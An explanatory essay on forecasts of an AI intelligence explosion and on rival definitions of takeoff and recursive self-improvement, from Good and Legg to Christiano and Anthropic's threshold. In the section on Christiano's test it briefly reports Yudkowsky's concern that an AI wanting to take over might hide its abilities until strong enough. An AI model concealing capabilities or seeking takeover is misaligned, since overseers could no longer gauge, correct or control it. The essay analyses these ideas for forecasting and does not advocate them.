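# Claims that AI progress will explode within a decade: definitions, evidence and track record

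## What was claimed in the late 2000s, and by whom

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones, so that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up. The idea goes back to the 1960s. Between about 2006 and 2011, several AI researchers and futurists predicted dates for it, or for the human-level AI they expected first, and some of those dates were only ten to fifteen years away. Shane Legg, a researcher from New Zealand who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the 2020s. Ben Goertzel, who led a small AI project called Novamente, thought ten years of serious effort might be enough. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and what he called the Singularity in 2045. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute in California (now the Machine Intelligence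 Research Institute, or MIRI), made a claim about how fast such a machine would improve but gave no date. They were in the minority, and in 2009 a panel of the main American society of AI researchers was sceptical of the whole idea.

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can. Superintelligence means a machine, or a collection of them, that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. Forecasters used different standards for human-level AI. Kurzweil used the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. Legg wrote in 2009 only of "roughly human level" AGI. In a much later interview, which The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he distinguished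 a "minimal" AGI, able to handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from a "full" one that could also produce new scientific theories or compose symphonies. Whether a forecast looks right can therefore depend on which definition is used.

### Machines in 2009

By 2009 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, and companies used AI to find patterns in data and to read printed text aloud to blind people. Each of these programs did one job, and AI still couldn't do most of what a small child does without thinking. In a talk recorded in Chao and Aggarwal's notes, *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (2006), Kurzweil granted that AI had developed in the opposite order to a child: machines could solve some problems that occupy adults, but nobody could tell one to tie a pair of shoelaces, an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

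Programs meant to be general were much weaker than the specialised ones. In 2009 Legg described one called MC-AIXI. It was a practical approximation of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent by his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. MC-AIXI taught itself to play noughts and crosses, paper-scissors-rock and a simple version of Pac-Man without built-in strategies, and was to learn draughts next. Goertzel's Novamente controlled a figure in a simulated world, where it was learning to play fetch and to remember that a hidden object still exists.

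Hardware looked far more promising. Forecasters measured it in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), roughly the number of sums a computer can do in a second. A petaflop machine does 10^15 and an exaflop machine 10^18. The fastest supercomputers of 2009 ran at one to two petaflops. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) reported that a desktop computer with two high-end graphics cards reached about 10^13 FLOPS on one common type of calculation.

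### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good published the reasoning behind all these forecasts in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers treats this passage as the basic argument for what people now often call the singularity, a word the forecasters used in several senses.

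Good's premises are weaker than his conclusion. They establish that the machine could design a better one, which could then design a third, but not how much better each machine would be or how long each round of design would take. If each round brought half the gain of the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first, however many rounds there were. An explosion needs gains that do not shrink in this way, or rounds that get shorter quickly enough to make up for it, and Good's paragraph contains no argument for either. Much of the later theory is an attempt to supply such an argument or to show that none exists.

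Good also defined his machine more strictly than his argument needs. He required it to surpass everyone at everything, but a machine that was superb at designing AI and poor at everything else could start the same loop. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often drop that condition, but flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the full wording. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

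### Legg's Halloween scenario

On 31 October 2009 Legg spoke for two hours to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. He had finished a doctorate on machine superintelligence the year before. David Wood, who chaired the meeting, announced him in *Machine super intelligence* (2009) as a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London. Legg's last slide was titled "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario". *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009), Wood's report of the evening, describes the scenario.

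Legg began with three assumptions about the early 2020s. The first was that desktop computers with a petaflop of computing power, as much as a 2009 supercomputer, would be widely available. A well-equipped PC in 2009 had 10^13 FLOPS, so this meant a hundredfold rise in about twelve years, or a doubling roughly every twenty-two months. Wood thought this was a modest extrapolation and not very contentious.

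Legg's second assumption was that researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks. In this early form of deep learning, a program is made of layers of simple connected units, and each layer learns to model the patterns in the layer below. The case for this assumption took up most of the talk.

The third was that scientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning. The learner tries things, receives rewards or penalties, and does more of what was rewarded. Neuroscientists had begun to study what each part of the brain's reward system does by switching parts on and off in genetically modified mice. Legg had asked a number of them whether they would have a good understanding of the system before 2020. They typically answered that they would have it well before then and already had a decent outline.

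The slide then listed two conclusions. The first was that, with cheap hardware, good learning algorithms and a working account of reward, many research groups would be building AGI systems modelled on the brain. The second was that some of these groups would get promising results and, because of them, be given time on supercomputers, which by then would be exaflop machines.

In the scenario's next step, a program that was almost at the human level on a petaflop desktop would move to a machine a thousand times as powerful, and superintelligence "might suddenly come into being", as Wood put it, with unpredictable results. Legg's last point was that nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI by then, that is, a method for ensuring that an AI stays safe for people however clever it becomes. Wood concluded that it would be reckless to count on AGI taking longer than Legg supposed.

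Whereas Good's machines get smarter because smarter machines design them, Legg's program gets smarter, at least at first, because its owners move it to a bigger computer. Its sudden jump therefore depends on how well it turns extra computation into intelligence, which nobody could measure in 2009 because no such program existed. One reader of Wood's report objected that no one had yet come close to matching a mouse, and that for all anyone knew the human level might take ten thousand exaflop machines. Hardware calculations could not show whether that reader was right, but if so, there would be no near-human program to scale up in the early 2020s.

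### A distribution, and an objection to its width

Two months later, in December 2009, Legg put numbers on the date in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his annual post reviewing his predictions. It started from a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years. The first points after 2010 represented machines already partly built, including a 20-petaflop machine due in little more than a year. A more speculative point represented the first exaflop machine, in 2019. Legg predicted about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, even if growth slowed somewhat after 2020. People had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that such growth could not last another decade, and he noted with some pleasure that they had been wrong both times.

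From this he concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore". The remaining problem was finding the right algorithms, and his evidence on that was uneven. He thought the brain looked like a sensible design for an AGI, and that scientists already understood one part of it, the reward system, well. It appeared to use temporal difference learning, a method from computer science in which the learner repeatedly compares the reward it expected with what it now has reason to expect, and uses the difference to correct its predictions. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, was "the really tough nut to crack". Legg doubted that neuroscientists studying it would be much use to AGI builders for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would get there without them, with deep belief networks and related methods becoming powerful enough to fill the cortex's role some time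 in the next ten years. He labelled this as a guess, and his whole timetable depended on it.

For ten years Legg had been predicting that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025 and that sceptics would deny it had happened. He now gave a full probability distribution, in which the most likely year was about 2025 and the mean was 2028. The mean was later because he gave enough probability to the years between 2030 and 2040 to raise the average. His 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036, leaving 10% for all other outcomes, including AGI arriving after 2036 or never.

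Carl Shulman, who worked with the Singularity Institute, criticised the range, but not the central date, in the first comment under the post. He thought that other people with similar ability and similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience would not all make forecasts that fell within the same eighteen years. Anyone who was 90% sure of that window therefore needed "a good explanation of why others are coming to different conclusions". His argument rests on the general principle that when equally informed people disagree, each has some reason to think the others may be right and should widen their range to allow for that.

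Legg answered that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and also thought about the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, but he conceded that the sample was quite likely biased, both by whom he chose to ask and by who chooses to study all three subjects. Shulman then gave the counterexample of Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, adding that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, which Legg did not expect to help AGI much. When Shulman asked why, Legg said he had limited exposure to the field, but what he had seen seemed shaky and speculative.

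Shulman had the stronger argument. A group selected for taking exponential computing growth and brain-inspired AGI seriously will tend to agree about dates, so its agreement adds little to the premises its members share. The forecasts were not independent either. An article carried by JD Supra, a legal publisher, traces Legg's original estimate to Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so the closeness of Legg's 2028 to Kurzweil's 2029 is weak confirmation of either. In a 2011 interview, Legg gave a wider range, with a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. His middle estimate had barely moved, but the upper end was now well beyond 2036.

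### Goertzel's ten years

Goertzel predicted a positive singularity by 2016, on the condition that people made a real effort to achieve it. His 2006 talk was titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* gives the title of his 2007 talk as "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try". At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity Institute organised, he told the audience that he had seven years left. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) noted the caveat that the original ten years had assumed a real effort.

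Goertzel (2007) explained the reasoning in a talk printed in a journal of the Terasem movement. He saw two routes to AGI. The first was to learn how the brain works and copy its processes. He thought this was nearly certain to succeed eventually, but science understood almost nothing about higher thought, and he guessed it would take until about 2040. The second was to take hints from cognitive science and build AGI with ordinary computer science. He thought this route "could quite possibly" produce powerful AGI by 2020 if there were a concerted effort to fund the field, which he said did not exist. He said he had picked that date "not quite out of a hat" and liked its ring. He also thought his own Novamente project might get there in five years if it had enough money and everything went right.

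Novamente had been a spare-time project since 2001 and had only just acquired three full-time staff, but Goertzel thought that a small group could do it. His computer-science approach did not have to wait for neuroscientists to map the brain. Novamente already had a detailed design, and he reckoned that his team had written perhaps 40% of the software, so he expected the remaining work to be mainly implementation and testing. Nobody would have to type in an adult's knowledge, because the team planned to build an artificial baby that would learn what it needed from its own experience and from a human teacher in the simulated world. The obstacle, he said, was that paying customers wanted pattern mining and language analysis, and none would fund the long job of building a system that could understand itself. In 2009 he was still asking his audience for money and C++ programmers.

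Goertzel named the main weakness himself: "Maybe we're not smart enough, maybe the designs we think of will fail." Writing 40% of the program did not mean the team was 40% of the way to a mind, because no one knew whether the finished design would think. The evidence at the time was a figure that walked awkwardly and played fetch. The dates are also hard to reconcile. The 2016 date for a positive singularity is four years earlier than the 2020 date for powerful AGI, although he did say that AGI might come much sooner than 2020. And if ten years of real effort were necessary and that effort had not yet begun in 2009, the countdown should still have been at ten years, not seven.

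### Kurzweil, Vinge and Yudkowsky

Kurzweil attached no such condition to his forecasts, because he thought that technology as a whole advances along smooth curves that no single funder can bend much. He gives two dates, which readers often merge. Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quote him as predicting that an AI will pass a valid Turing test, and so reach human-level intelligence, in 2029. He predicts the singularity by 2045, meaning that people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines. The second date first drew wide attention in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reconstructed the argument and found that it rests largely on extrapolating hardware progress and on a guess at how much machine computation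 it would take to disrupt human society.

Hardware also needs software, which Kurzweil expected to come from the brain. At a July 2006 meeting where Chao and Aggarwal took notes, he told fellows of the AAAI, the American AI society, that a machine able to pass the Turing test would arrive within 25 years. He said that the resolution of brain scanning and the quantity of brain data were doubling every year, and that the brain's design was of manageable size because the human genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. The genome argument is the weaker one, because a small genome can produce a brain that is very hard to understand, and a developing brain also depends on a body and years of experience that the genome does not contain.

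Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who named the singularity, said in 1993 that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010). His bar was higher than Legg's, or than Kurzweil's for 2029, because he meant the arrival of creatures who surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", whether people build them or become them.

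In a 2007 post for MIRI's blog, Yudkowsky divided talk of the singularity into three schools and objected to running them together. Kurzweil's school holds that technological change accelerates along predictable curves. Vinge's holds that nobody can foresee a world with minds smarter than our own. The third, which Yudkowsky shared with Good, holds that intelligence able to improve intelligence creates a feedback loop. The three support each other in their mild forms but conflict in their strong ones. If smarter-than-human AI sets off a runaway loop, the smooth curve breaks at that moment, and nobody can predict the following decades by extending it. A person therefore can't consistently take the year 2045 from Kurzweil and the suddenness from Yudkowsky. Kurzweil himself rejected the suddenness, and the essay *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* lists him among the critics of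 a rapid takeoff, which means a quick climb from about the human level to far beyond it.

Yudkowsky made his clearest claim in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that "at some point" in the development of AI there would probably be a fast, local increase in capability, which he called "FOOM". Fast meant weeks or hours, not years or decades, and local meant that one AI would pull far enough ahead of everything else to deliver in a short time technology that would take people decades. Ten days later he relaxed the condition on speed, writing that a rise lasting two years would still support the argument. He gave no year in either statement. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) addressed timing in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where they wrote that nobody could either rule out human-level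 AI within the next few decades or have much confidence in it.

### When, how fast, and on what condition

Legg gave a date for human-level AGI, with a probability attached, but was unsure how fast AI would improve after that. He said in 2011 that the AGI's human makers would probably be the ones to scale it up to something well beyond human level, after which it might start to improve itself. Self-improvement might then go very fast, or it might prove impossible because even the best algorithms could gain less and less from extra computing power. Yudkowsky was confident that improvement would be fast, though he gave no date. He and his colleagues acknowledged that returns could diminish, but still expected rapid improvement because spare hardware might by then be plentiful and human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the best possible design.

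A claim about when human-level AI will arrive can be checked once the date passes, provided that people agree on what counts as human-level, though a probability distribution like Legg's is not refuted merely because its most likely year goes by. A claim about the speed of progress is harder to test because it concerns what happens once machines can do AI research. The years before that point provide only indirect evidence, and the arrival date would not settle whether the claim is true. Good's mistaken date counts against his judgement of how hard the problem was, but it does not affect his 1965 argument about what such a machine would do.

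Nearly every forecast has conditions, which further complicate the scoring. When Legg repeated his at the end of 2011, he added the proviso that nothing crazy such as a nuclear war should happen, and Vinge spoke of the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome. These provisos assume only that events take their ordinary course, so if they do and no AGI comes, the forecast has failed. Goertzel's forecast instead depended on a level of funding that he said did not exist. If 2016 or 2020 passed without AGI and without that funding, his forecast remained untested. Judging it would require knowing how much money and work counts as really trying, and he gave no figure.

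## What counts as an intelligence explosion or a takeoff

Predictions of an intelligence explosion are also hard to score because people disagree about what would count as one. In February 2026 the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 12* announced that the explosion had begun, on the grounds that AI was "meaningfully accelerating its own development". Seven months later, Naam (2026) made the sceptical case in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*. The two could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether an explosion had begun, because the newsletter's standard is a noticeable speed-up, whereas the introduction to Naam's essay describes a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM" that ends in a technological singularity.

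An intelligence explosion is also different from a takeoff. The explosion is the loop that Good described, and it is one possible cause of a takeoff. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it, or in which its progress or effects speed up sharply, whatever the reason. Legg's Halloween scenario, with its move to a bigger computer, begins as a takeoff without an explosion. An explosion could also happen without a fast takeoff if each round of design took several years.

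### From human level to superintelligence

Yudkowsky's foom of 2008 must be both fast and local, meaning that a single AI pulls decades ahead of everyone else within weeks, or within two years on his looser version. Hanson had opened their debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company owns tools that each help improve the others, and it keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries.

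Hanson thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system as tools for making better tools. The team gained no great lead and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. A local takeoff requires large gains that stay inside one project, and Hanson listed reasons why they might not stay there, such as leaks of information and shared technical standards. People often leave the single-project condition out of the definition. The foreword to the published debate describes foom simply as AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly. That description would include ten companies advancing rapidly together, which Yudkowsky's definition excludes.

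The starting point of a takeoff is less clear. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the argument, gives Yudkowsky's range as a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the period from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In a passage that Tyler quotes in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Bostrom wrote that this might take "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. On this scale, the two-year rise that Yudkowsky would accept as foom is only moderate.

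The start of Bostrom's takeoff is hard to identify in practice. Tyler points out that a machine of "roughly human-level" intelligence will probably be vastly better than people in some fields and vastly worse in others. The takeoff could start when AI matches people at most tasks or only when it matches them at all of them, and those two points might be years apart.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, avoids some of this by defining milestones in terms of the jobs an AI could do. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two of the group's milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can take over AI research, though perhaps nothing else. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) could automate all white-collar work. The time between the two milestones measures the speed of takeoff. If they came three months apart, the takeoff would be fast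 by almost anyone's standard. Both milestones are defined by what a system can do, so neither requires any company to have replaced its staff.

Superintelligence, the end point of a takeoff, also has several definitions. Mowshowitz writes that forecasters typically mean AIs that can do approximately everything better than you. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a higher threshold, a system more capable than large organisations of people. *Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI* sets a much lower one, performance above the human level within a bounded task, which would include the chess computers of the 1990s.

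### The shape of the curve

Some people define an explosion by how progress grows, without specifying a level of intelligence. Under exponential growth, a quantity always takes the same time to double. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. In the simplest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and so on. These times add up to two years, at which point the formula gives infinity. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

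Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and his former supervisor Hutter, note that only hyperbolic growth has a singularity in this sense, although people now use the word for any rapid takeoff. They call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because in finite systems friction typically slows growth long before the singularity and produces an S-curve. The realistic claim is therefore that the growth rate of AI keeps rising for some time. A single jump to a faster but steady growth rate, however large, would not fit that claim.

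The shape of the growth curve also depends on the unit of measurement. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (raw computing power multiplied by improvements in algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. If each tenfold increase added one fixed step of ability, effective compute would grow exponentially while ability rose in a straight line. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives an example of how steady growth can look sudden. Suppose an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200 it transforms society. The rate of improvement is the same in both years, so someone with the right graph would see a smooth line, while everyone else would see an explosion.

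### The economy and technology as a whole

Hanson defines a takeoff as a sharp and lasting fall in the time the world economy takes to double, so his definition needs no measure of intelligence. Groups of tools that improve one another have always helped growth a little, but Hanson wrote in his debate with Yudkowsky that at most three bursts of such improvement in history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. Takeoffs in his sense are therefore rare, and they are global because the definition includes everyone's output.

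Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the economic definition more exact in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, and over eight years before it first doubled in two. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. In Christiano's sense, a takeoff is slow if the four-year doubling comes first and fast if output doubles in one year without that earlier doubling. In a slow takeoff, governments have some years of obvious upheaval in which to prepare.

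The word "slow" is misleading. Christiano's slow takeoff would still be the fastest growth in history, since world output now doubles about every 25 years. On Bostrom's scale, a change over a few years is moderate, so two people could both predict a slow takeoff while one expects upheaval within a decade and the other expects it to take a century.

Christiano's test is useful because anyone can apply it to published statistics, but it gives no result if neither doubling happens. Yudkowsky also objected that the danger he was worried about might not show up in output. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the road for years after they worked, so that useful AI added little to growth. An AI that wanted to take over might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to succeed. In either case the economy would look ordinary until very late. This is a good objection to using output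 as a warning sign, but it also makes Yudkowsky's own prediction harder to test, because if we would see ordinary growth before a foom, it can't count as evidence against one.

The research organisation Forethought uses technological progress as its measure, a middle ground between measuring AI itself and measuring the economy. Its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, a speed-up of at least tenfold. A century of progress here means the progress one would expect by 2125 at the average pace of the last hundred years. To illustrate the speed-up, the paper compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. On that timeline, the first people walk on the Moon in mid-1929, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from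 the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

According to the paper, AI would not speed up every field equally. Mathematics and computer science could move fastest because researchers can do much of the work by reasoning or simulation, whereas drug development has to wait for slow and expensive experiments. This unevenness makes the definition hard to apply, because technological progress has no agreed unit. If AI delivered a century of progress in mathematics and fifteen years of progress in medicine in one decade, someone would have to decide how much each field counts. The paper's historical examples illustrate the scale of progress but don't show how to weight the fields.

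### AI research done by AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, in repeated rounds. The post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes two versions of the idea. In the "easy" version, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In the "hard" version, an AI keeps its memories and goals while redesigning itself in ways that go beyond changing the numbers it learned in training. Yudkowsky's early descriptions of an AI that rewrites its own cognitive functions are closer to the hard version. Reports of automated research at AI companies are evidence about the easy version.

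Even the easy version needs a threshold, since AI can do anything from a tenth of the research to all of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement "full" when systems can do all the work of building their successors. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, says the world is in the "early-to-middle stages" of recursive self-improvement because current AI speeds up the training of future models, but also describes the process as "autonomous runaway" acceleration, which is a much stronger condition. Mowshowitz accepts that the process has no single starting moment but finds it useful to identify a point by which it has clearly begun in earnest. At that point, according to Mowshowitz, people are increasingly out of the loop, progress is accelerating, and it should be expected to keep accelerating through what would previously have been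 many years of progress. The last condition is a forecast, so observers could confirm only afterwards that the point had come.

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, discussed the terminology of recursive self-improvement in a November 2026 post. Names for stages would help if people could measure where each one begins. One candidate measure is the effective workforce of each leading American AI company. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball expected this workforce to grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, as AI took over research and engineering. But counting it requires deciding how much AI work equals one employee, and that amount would differ between writing code and choosing what to research.

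Anthropic's safety policy sets a more exact threshold, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Acceleration counts as dramatic when the company sees, or expects to see, overall AI capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

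"Twice as fast" must refer to a particular quantity, because AI speeds up some parts of the process far more than others. Overall capability depends on software and on the computing power used for training, and AI researchers do not directly provide more chips. Cotra estimates that software must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speedup to about 10 times after some months. A company could then truthfully report both that AI had made its researchers ten times as fast and that its models were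 improving twice as fast.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also distinguishes when AI fully automates AI research from whether progress then keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. For Davidson, the key question is whether the loop of AI improving AI is strong enough to accelerate even with computing power held fixed. A company could fully automate AI research without causing an intelligence explosion if progress then slowed because each new idea was harder to find than the last.

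### Tyler's case that it is already happening

Good's explosion begins with a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, but Tim Tyler argues that the process needs only an intelligent system able to modify its own algorithm. He says people and machines working together already form such a system. No one could design a modern processor without computers, or build one without sophisticated machinery. Software also now does much of the routine work of programming, such as managing memory, rearranging code to make it easier to read, finding errors and running tests.

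Tyler also expects no great jump when people finally stop taking part, because by then machines will be writing most of the code and progress will already be rapid. People will review the machines' work less and less often as their confidence in it grows. The essay traces the whole process back to the first brains. It quotes an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that the largest nervous systems doubled in size about every fifteen million years after the Cambrian explosion, whereas the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two.

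Tyler is partly right. People and machines form a loop, and a company that hands over its research bit by bit will have no particular day on which the loop closes. Tyler also points out that the designers are networks of people using machines, and that both the networks and the machines improve. This answers the common argument that the explosion cannot have started because people still design the machines and individual people are not getting cleverer.

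But Tyler's conditions held in 1950 and in 2009, and they would still hold if AI progress slowed to a tenth of its present speed tomorrow, because people would go on using machines to improve machines. People will do this in every plausible future, so seeing it happen is no reason to expect fast progress next year rather than slow. *Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI* starts from nearly the same broad meaning, defining recursive self-improvement as any improvement that compounds. It reaches the more sensible conclusion that the label alone is hardly noteworthy, because language, culture and technology have compounded for a very long time.

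Moravec's figures do not resolve the problem with the definition, because they do not show a single accelerating curve. They put two different measures under the same name: the size of brains, which increased through natural selection, and the processing power of controllers, which engineers increased.

Tyler's essay predicts that people will leave the loop gradually and that progress will not jump when they do. Unlike the prediction in the title, this one could fail. It would be wrong if a company stopped reviewing its AI's changes one month and its progress rose tenfold the next. Much like Christiano's claim, it is about how smooth progress will be, and one could accept it without agreeing that an explosion is under way.

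### One imagined year under each definition

Suppose that for one year AI software improves at four times its old pace, people still approve every change to the AI systems, and world economic growth rises from 3% to 6%. The table shows whether that year would meet each definition.

| Definition | What it measures | Threshold | Clock | Does the year count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's foom | One AI's lead over everyone else | Technology that would take people decades | Weeks or hours; later, up to two years | No. Software gains four years in one, and nothing shows that a single AI is far ahead. |
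| Bostrom's takeoff | General intelligence | From human level to superintelligence | Days (fast), months or years (moderate), decades or more (slow) | Unknown. The history does not state how capable the AI is. |
| Hanson's growth change | Doubling time of the world economy | A large and lasting fall | Long enough to show that it lasts | Not yet. The doubling time halves, but only for a year so far. |
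| Christiano's test | Order of output doublings | A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Four years and one year | Undecided. Neither doubling has happened. |
| Tyler's explosion | People and machines improving machines | Any such improvement | None | Yes, like every year before it. |
| *Monday AI Radar 12* | AI's effect on its own development | A "meaningful" acceleration | None | Yes, if AI caused the speed-up. |
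| Forethought's century in a decade | All technology | A hundred years of progress | Ten years or less | No. Even fourfold progress in every field would give only forty years in a decade. |
| Hyperbolic growth, as in Genewein and colleagues | How the growth rate changes | A rate that rises as AI improves | Several doublings | No. The new pace is steady. |
| AI Futures Project | Jobs that AI can do | SAR, then TED-AI | The gap between them | Unknown. Human approval may be necessary or a formality. |
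| Anthropic's policy | Overall AI capabilities | Twice the fastest earlier rate, because of AI | A sustained period | Probably, if AI caused the speed-up. |
| Davidson's explosion | AI progress with computing power fixed | Continuing acceleration after full automation | Until superintelligence | No. The pace is steady, and full automation is not established. |

The entry for Anthropic's policy needs some arithmetic, because its threshold concerns overall capability and the imagined year specifies only software progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives recent growth rates of about 4.5 times a year for training computing power and 3 times a year for the efficiency of training algorithms. These factors multiply, so their natural logarithms add, and the old pace is 1.50 plus 1.10, or 2.60. With software progress four times as fast, the total is 5.90, about 2.3 times the old pace.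 Counting the improvements that developers make after the main training, which the paper puts at a further 3 times a year, raises the ratio to about 2.8. Either figure exceeds Anthropic's twofold threshold, provided that the old pace was the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much.

Growth of 6% a year would fall well short of even the mildest stage of Christiano's test, an eight-year doubling of the world economy, which needs about 9% a year. The economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in about 12 at 6%. Hanson gave no exact number in the debate for a "substantial" change, so an economist could argue that a lasting rise from 3% to 6% would qualify. But that rise would only double the growth rate, and farming and industry raised it by far more.

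Whether people approve each change matters for only some of the definitions. Their approval rules out full autonomy, and therefore the strictest form of recursive self-improvement, but it doesn't show that people are doing the research. The imagined history also doesn't specify how much control they have. An engineer who rejects half of an AI's proposals has real control over the direction of the work, while one who approves ten thousand a day without reading them has very little.

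### What a checkable claim must specify

With so many definitions, someone who predicted an explosion can almost always find one that fits what happened. If the year is quiet, Tyler's version is still true. If software progress speeds up, they can call that the explosion, even though the original prediction was that machines would soon leave people far behind. Before any result was in, Yudkowsky openly changed his figure from weeks to two years. Making the same change after a disappointing year would let a failed forecast pass as correct.

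Sceptics can also keep changing what counts as a takeoff. They can deny that one has begun because people still write some of the code, then because people still approve it, and then because world output has not doubled. Each condition may be reasonable, but a sceptic who names the next one only after AI has met the last can't be wrong. Legg predicted such denials in 2009.

The undecided rows of the table show what a forecaster needs to state in advance. The history left out how capable the AI was, so Bostrom's definition gave no answer. It also left out the cause, so the policy threshold gave only a conditional one. A forecaster who predicts acceleration needs to name the measure, the baseline period, the size of the increase and how long it must last. The forecaster should also state whether the pace must keep rising or only be higher than before, and whether acceleration at one company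 is enough. If the claim concerns recursive self-improvement, the forecaster has to define what people may still do, because approving a finished model is a different role from choosing every experiment.

The measure must also keep its meaning as scores rise. On a test marked out of 100, a gain from 20 to 40 may be much easier or much harder than one from 70 to 90, and scores can't exceed 100. A claim that progress has doubled requires a scale on which equal steps represent comparable improvements, or at least a rule, chosen beforehand, for converting scores into another quantity such as effective compute.

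Anthropic's threshold meets many of these conditions. It has a number, a baseline and a requirement about the cause. But its wording has two weaknesses. "Observe or expect" lets the company declare the threshold met based on a forecast, and careful readers may interpret "plausibly" differently. If the evidence about the cause is confidential, outsiders also have to trust whoever has seen it.

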